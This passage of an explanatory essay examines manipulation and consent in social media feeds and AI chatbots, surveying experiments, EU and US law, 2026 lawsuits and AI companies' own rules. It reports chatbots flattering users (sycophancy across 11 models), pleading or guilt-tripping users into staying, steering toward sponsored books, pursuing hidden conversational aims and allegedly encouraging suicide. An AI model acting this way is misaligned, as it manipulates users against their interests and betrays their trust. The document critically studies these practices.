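A third way to test revealed preference is to ask people about individual posts. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They mixed these with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the user whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

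People rated the posts in Twitter's ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than recent posts, and they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political posts. The ranked posts also expressed considerably more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend longer on the site, so people spent more time there without getting much more of what they said they wanted.

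Stated preferences have problems too. People may be more high-minded in a survey than they are after a long day at work, and the survey asked about single posts rather than an evening's scrolling. When Milli and her colleagues reordered the same posts according to people's answers, the feed contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped posts attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant for each user without improving public debate.

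### Tests that assistants have not had

Researchers don't appear to have repeated the time-limit experiment with assistants, and nobody seems to have asked adult users what they would pay for everyone to give assistants up. The month-long chatbot trials can't show whether users choose the time they spend, because researchers told participants to use the chatbot and often assigned the topics. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which covers the trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, acknowledges that this may have produced unnatural patterns of use.

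*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games, then followed up with them four weeks after they finished. Only 14 of 65 chatbot users had carried on after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 game players. This suggests that companion chatbots aren't especially habit-forming for people assigned to use them, but people who seek them out may react differently. Carrying on also doesn't show a lack of self-control, since the players may simply have liked the games.

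The closest thing to a collective-trap experiment is *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, in which Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom how much they would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to a leading AI platform. Demand rose steeply with the share of other teenagers using AI. According to *Parents trapped between circuits*, from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a fifth of the parents who supported a ban but allowed their children to use AI were afraid their children would fall behind. Because these parents were worried about competition at school and were choosing for someone else, their answers don't show how many adults feel trapped into using assistants themselves.

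Asking people what they want may also work less well for assistants than for platforms. In the Twitter study, people's answers revealed a problem that their engagement had hidden. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people often prefer a flattering chatbot, so a developer who gave users what they asked for could make an assistant more sycophantic. To find out what users would want on reflection, the developer would first have to tell them how flattery might affect them.

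### Telling users about a chatbot's strategy

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, researchers told users about a chatbot's strategy after they had used it. For about a month, 22 adults talked to the chatbot, Day, which had instructions either to keep probing a subject or to change topics often. Interviewers then reviewed the conversations with them, showed them excerpts from other people's, and finally revealed Day's profile of them, its stored memories and its goals for each conversation.

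One participant called Day "the mastermind of our conversation", while another compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. A third participant would have preferred not to know, because he thought he would keep looking for hooks. Half of the participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to be learning about them but had only been following its instructions. Twelve wanted more control, such as being able to tell Day not to dig so deep when they were tired.

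The researchers recommend "translucent design", which lets users see a chatbot's strategy when they ask. This would suit the man who didn't want to know, but someone who doesn't suspect a hidden aim has no reason to ask. It would be better to state the aim at the start and leave the details of the method for those who want them. The study was small, its participants were mostly young, and it didn't measure whether the disclosure made Day less persuasive.

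Experiments on persuasion suggest that the content of a disclosure matters. The "Sponsored" label in the book experiment had no significant effect, whereas Smith and colleagues greatly weakened a chatbot's influence by pointing out its tactics as it used them. Readers could learn from the label that someone stood to gain from the sale, but not that the chatbot was making the other books sound dull. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

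### What valid consent would require

A runner who installs an app to nag her gives valid consent because she knows what the app is meant to get her to do and roughly how, and she can delete it. Someone who uses a feed or chatbot for hours doesn't necessarily meet any of these conditions.

A user doesn't know a product's aim unless she knows whose goal it serves. A company can truthfully describe a feed as "personalised for you" without mentioning that it selects posts to keep her on it longer.

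A user can consent to a feed without knowing its ranking formula, just as a patient can consent to an anaesthetic without understanding its chemistry. But the patient must know that it will make him unconscious, and the user should know what kind of effect to expect, such as that the feed may learn which feelings keep her scrolling. A company can't warn her about a pattern it hasn't discovered, but it can tell her that it hasn't looked for such patterns and let her decide whether to take the risk. Agreeing to "whatever works" is much weaker consent, because she can't foresee what she is agreeing to.

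Someone with a self-control problem can close an app at any time but may predictably fail to. She has more control if she can set a limit for tomorrow that she can't remove on impulse. Allcott and his co-authors note that most built-in phone tools let people override their limits immediately. In their experiment, some participants had to wait two to twenty minutes to override theirs, which gave the temptation time to pass.

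The students who stayed on Instagram because of their friends had a bad alternative, but that doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it, because the surgeon didn't make him ill. Similarly, a platform isn't responsible for everything a user would miss if she left. But if it deliberately makes being away more painful, it can't treat her decision to stay as full consent.

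### Consent in the three cases

In the feed case, the user may know the aim but not the method. Her scrolling can't count as consent to the method, because the software selected the posts to make her scroll. In the model, the party photographs may have a high p and a low v. Leaving might not feel like a solution, since she would then worry about missing the next invitation. If the company told her about the pattern and let her turn such posts down in advance, her choice to keep them would be much better evidence of what she wanted.

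The companion case depends on what the user agreed to before he said goodbye. He might have chosen a clingy character after reading that it would beg him to stay, much as someone chooses an app that nags. If he didn't agree to this, his goodbye is the clearest statement of what he wants, and the plea is an attempt to change his mind. Even if he did agree, he should be able to switch the pleas off. By leaving, he may lose a companion that remembers a year of his life, though not a network of friends. The company makes leaving harder if it won't let him take those memories elsewhere.

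Time hardly matters in the adviser case. The borrower wants a quick answer, and a short conversation may mean that she got a good one or that she trusted a bad one. She can't consent to a secret payment. If a clear label told her about the sponsor's interest, she could accept a sponsored recommendation in return for a free service. But that agreement wouldn't cover an assistant that hid cheaper loans or described them unfairly, unless it told her about that too. Similarly, when she approves a purchase for an agent, she agrees to buy the product but may not know why the agent chose it.

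## Where laws, courts and company rules draw the line

A secret payment for a loan recommendation would probably break consumer law in Europe and the United States. It is much less clear that any law stops a companion chatbot from making a user feel guilty about leaving, or a feed from learning that party photographs keep a lonely person scrolling. Most legal rules require deception or harm, as the fourth view does. But legislators have begun to restrict some designs without requiring either, mainly to protect children.

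### European Union law

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system breaks the main rule, in Article 5, if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
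3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 requires both a process harm (the second condition) and an outcome harm (the fourth). The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate people, but "objective or effect" suggests that intent isn't necessary. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. Under the guidelines, a company therefore can't defend itself by saying that a plea emerged in training. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the words mean.

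In practice, the harm condition probably excludes more cases. A user who stays ten minutes longer because a chatbot pleaded with him has not suffered significant harm. If the pleading keeps him up until two every morning, he may have, since the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Steering him to a loan at 8% instead of 6% might cause significant harm if the loan is a mortgage, but steering him to a dull e-book would not.

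Article 5 also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't on that list, but the feed case might still qualify if the user were 14 and the system exploited a vulnerability typical of her age.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not users are harmed, and is close to the idea that manipulation wrongs people by interfering with their autonomy. The article's examples are modest, such as repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, or making a service harder to leave than to join. The article applies only to services that spread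 users' content to the public, so it usually doesn't cover a private conversation with an assistant. It also doesn't apply to practices covered by older consumer and data protection law, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can be a misleading omission.

The same Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create, including risks to mental wellbeing. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design features breach the Act, according to longform.social. This fits the third view, since the Commission objects to how the product holds people, not to anything it tells them. The finding is not a final decision, and the company can contest it.

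The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative interfaces and addictive design across consumer services. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, so the Act is not yet binding in December 2026.

### American statutes

The main federal consumer law in the United States resembles the fourth view. It prohibits both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces this law, said in 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. An assistant that cost a million borrowers $20 each could therefore be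 unfair. The harder question for feeds is whether users can reasonably avoid the injury. A company can say that users are free to close the app, and its critics can cite the evidence about self-control and about friends who all use the same platform.

California has gone further to protect children. A 2024 law forbids companies to give minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, defined mainly as a feed that selects posts using information about the user or their device. The law applies without proof that a particular child was deceived or harmed. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law in a free-speech challenge.

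California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 1, 2026, mostly addresses deception and safety. Companies must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. An earlier draft would have required companies to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement, which would have been most of the law's support for the third view. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, similarly requires regular reminders and a procedure for users at risk of suicide.

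None of this prohibits the plea in the companion case, because a chatbot can remind someone that it is artificial and then beg him to stay. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, does address such pleas, but only when the user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation.

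### The social media trials

American juries first considered these questions in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million, plus another $3 million in punitive damages. Jurors held Meta 70% responsible and Google 30%, according to the University of Sydney's *Meta and Google just lost a landmark social media addiction case* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

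Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app." In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta and Google have both appealed.

The case concerned the design of the companies' platforms, including endless scrolling and autoplay (Scientific American, 2026). Carolina Rossini, a scholar of technology law, writes that this was the first American jury asked whether a platform's design could itself make a company liable for a dangerous product. The jurors found that both companies knew their services were, or were likely to be, dangerous to minors and failed to give adequate warning.

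One reason for this focus is Section 230, a 1996 statute that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain, so a plaintiff can challenge it without blaming the company for anyone's words. The feed case would be harder to bring because the harm comes from which posts the system chose, and the company could argue that choosing posts is what publishers do.

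In the same week, a New Mexico jury reached a verdict against Meta on a different theory, deception, which fits the fourth view. It imposed $375 million in civil penalties for misrepresenting how safe Meta's platforms were for children, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies’ accountability*. In August a judge there ordered Meta to pay an additional sum of more than half a billion dollars and to change some of its features, as Radsch (2026) describes in *Courts Find Platforms Addictive and Dangerous by Design*. The judge treated the platform as a public nuisance, apparently for the first time. Public nuisance law protects a community rather than only individual users, which fits the argument that small losses to many people add up.

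A second Los Angeles trial never reached a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled a few days later (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The main test of the addiction theory therefore remains one jury's finding about one woman, which is under appeal.

### Meta's settlement with the states

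In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. They alleged that Meta had built features that drove compulsive use by young people and had misled the public about the risks. Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" (PBS, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Just over a week into the trial, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Florida rejected the settlement and said it would go to trial (Orlando Weekly). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement doesn't prove any of them. The settlement still needed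 a judge's approval when the states announced it.

The settlement terms in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) address both deception and attention capture. They bar Meta from making misleading statements about safety, but most of the other terms concern attention. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It must also silence notifications during school hours and at night, hide the number of likes, and offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised.

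The time limit applies however worthwhile the posts are, so it would protect the evenings of a teenager learning French even if her feed showed only good things. The unpersonalised feed is more directly relevant to the feed case, because a teenager who chose it would still see photographs of a party she had missed, but no system would have selected them because they kept her scrolling.

About $5 billion of the money depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, the daily limit falls to one hour and the nightly block increases to nine hours. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another." This argument serves Meta's interest in not losing users to its rivals, but it also fits the evidence that many students would rather leave a platform together than alone.

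*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who found gaps in the agreement. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it does not restrict endless scrolling, although that feature was part of the case in Los Angeles. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the auditor's reports to stay confidential. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, wants someone other than Meta to measure how much harm young people still experience. Otherwise, Meta could comply with every term and outsiders would not know whether teenagers were better off.

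### Suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

States have since turned to chatbots, and Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. In an 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves. It also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

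On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits against OpenAI, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

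People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion, which led people to trust it and spend more time with it. In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general accuses the chatbot of "pretending to be their fake friend." This is the second view's complaint about betrayed trust, but the main legal claim is about what OpenAI told the public. That claim would be much weaker if the company had advertised ChatGPT as a flatterer whose advice nobody should rely on, even if every conversation had gone the same way.

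OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would continue to add safeguards. It cited parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. No court has yet decided whether the states' allegations are true. OpenAI has described the flattery in its 2025 update as a mistake, but that may help it less in court than in a moral argument, because a consumer-protection claim generally doesn't require proof of intent to deceive.

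Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, before any state had sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company exposed children to harmful conversations and presented a dangerous product as safe entertainment. Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for users under 18, which it describes as a safety measure, and it has also settled families' lawsuits. Neither step is an admission, so Kentucky still has to prove its case.

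An earlier ruling in one of those family suits suggests how courts may treat companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue a claim that Character.AI was a defective product, but only over the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations. That line is difficult to draw with a chatbot. The companion's plea is part of a conversation, but a company may have trained the chatbot to make such pleas, and the training is part of the design.

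Chatbot companies may also have less legal protection than platforms. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The statute shields a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's words are not a user's post. American law has so far treated writing sentences differently from choosing among posts, although the first view holds that the two are morally alike.

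### What the companies forbid

Company rules on manipulation are often stricter than the law, though few outsiders can enforce them. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which would rule out the plea in the companion case even if the user enjoyed staying. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign, an idea taken almost directly from the hidden-influence account. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it is good for them and not out of compulsion. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but they may not turn it against their users.

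OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic or steer users towards an agenda, whether by psychological manipulation or leaving out relevant facts. Selective emphasis also counts as steering. The chatbots in the e-book experiment did this when they described the unsponsored books flatly. OpenAI also asks its models to support users' relationships with other people and avoid encouraging emotional dependence.

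Google DeepMind's rule is different because it concerns what a model could do. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability at which it must take extra precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm on a large scale as a likely result. The rule therefore doesn't prohibit a small guilt trip at the end of a conversation, but it would cover a persuasive model that distorted an election, even if nobody had deliberately trained it to manipulate. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework for severe risks in April 2025 and now deals with it through the Model Spec and its rules for users.

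Anthropic and OpenAI have made opposite choices about advertising. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would carry no advertisements and that advertisers would not influence its answers. OpenAI accepts advertisements but promises that they will not affect what ChatGPT recommends, and that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If OpenAI keeps both promises, the adviser case can't arise from its advertising, and ChatGPT lacks one of the main incentives behind a feed. The second promise is narrow, however, because a company that doesn't optimise for time spent can still choose the version of a product that brings people back most often.

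Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant in many countries to personalise the posts and advertisements they see, although it excludes sensitive topics such as health and religion. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking may then see advertisements for boots. On the second view, using her question this way needs more justification than learning from her clicks, because she was asking for help when she mentioned hiking.

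### Evidence of compliance

Little independent evidence exists on whether the companies follow these rules, and some of it is discouraging. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025. Cheng and colleagues later found sycophancy in all 11 models they studied, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In these cases the models fell short of what the rules ask for, but that doesn't show that anyone deliberately ignored the rules.

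In the e-book experiment, models from five companies promoted sponsored books when the researchers told them to, so any rules their developers had written did not reliably stop them. Google DeepMind's researchers have measured how often Gemini 3 Pro uses manipulative tactics. A capability threshold requires this kind of study, but this one was limited to single sessions with paid volunteers and falls far short of showing severe harm on a large scale.

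Advertising promises are partly easier to check. Anyone can see whether an advertisement is labelled. It is harder to tell whether the advertisement has influenced the answer above it, but researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertising and compare the recommendations. Such a test could not verify what OpenAI optimises for, because that would require the company's training records. Meta's settlement gives an auditor access to internal documents of that kind, but the companies' voluntary rules on manipulation give outsiders no comparable right.

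### Intent, harm and design compared

The legal rules differ most on whether anyone has to prove harm.

| Rule | Mainly covers | Must the company have intended it? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Feeds and assistants that use AI | No, the effect is enough | Yes, significant harm that is at least likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Platform interfaces | No | No |
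| US federal consumer law | Both | Generally no | Not for deception; substantial injury for unfairness |
| Negligence, as in Los Angeles | Feeds so far | No, carelessness is enough | Yes, to the person suing |
| California's law on addictive feeds | Feeds for minors | No | No |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | No | No, though users need an injury to sue |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | Companion chatbots used by minors | Not in general | No |

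These rules treat intent similarly for feeds and assistants. Under almost all of them, a company cannot defend itself by showing that nobody meant to manipulate anyone, although intent can affect the size of a penalty. The law is therefore closer to Graff's comparison with negligence than to the standard accounts of manipulation.

The rules on harm depend more on the user's age than on the product. California and Washington both restrict designs for minors without requiring proof that a particular child was harmed. An adult who regrets time spent on a feed or with an AI companion usually has to show a false statement or a serious injury. Legislators can defend this difference by saying that adults are better judges of how to spend their time, though the experiments in which adults chose to limit their own use give reason to doubt that they always are.

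The rules for feeds and assistants differ most on design. Rules for feeds mostly limit time, notifications and personalisation, whatever the posts contain. Rules for chatbots focus on what the software says, such as whether it discloses that it is artificial or how it responds to someone who mentions suicide. Part of the reason is practical. A regulator can test a companion chatbot by sending it a thousand goodbyes and counting the replies that plead with the user to stay, but would need the ranking system's records to find a similar pattern in a feed.
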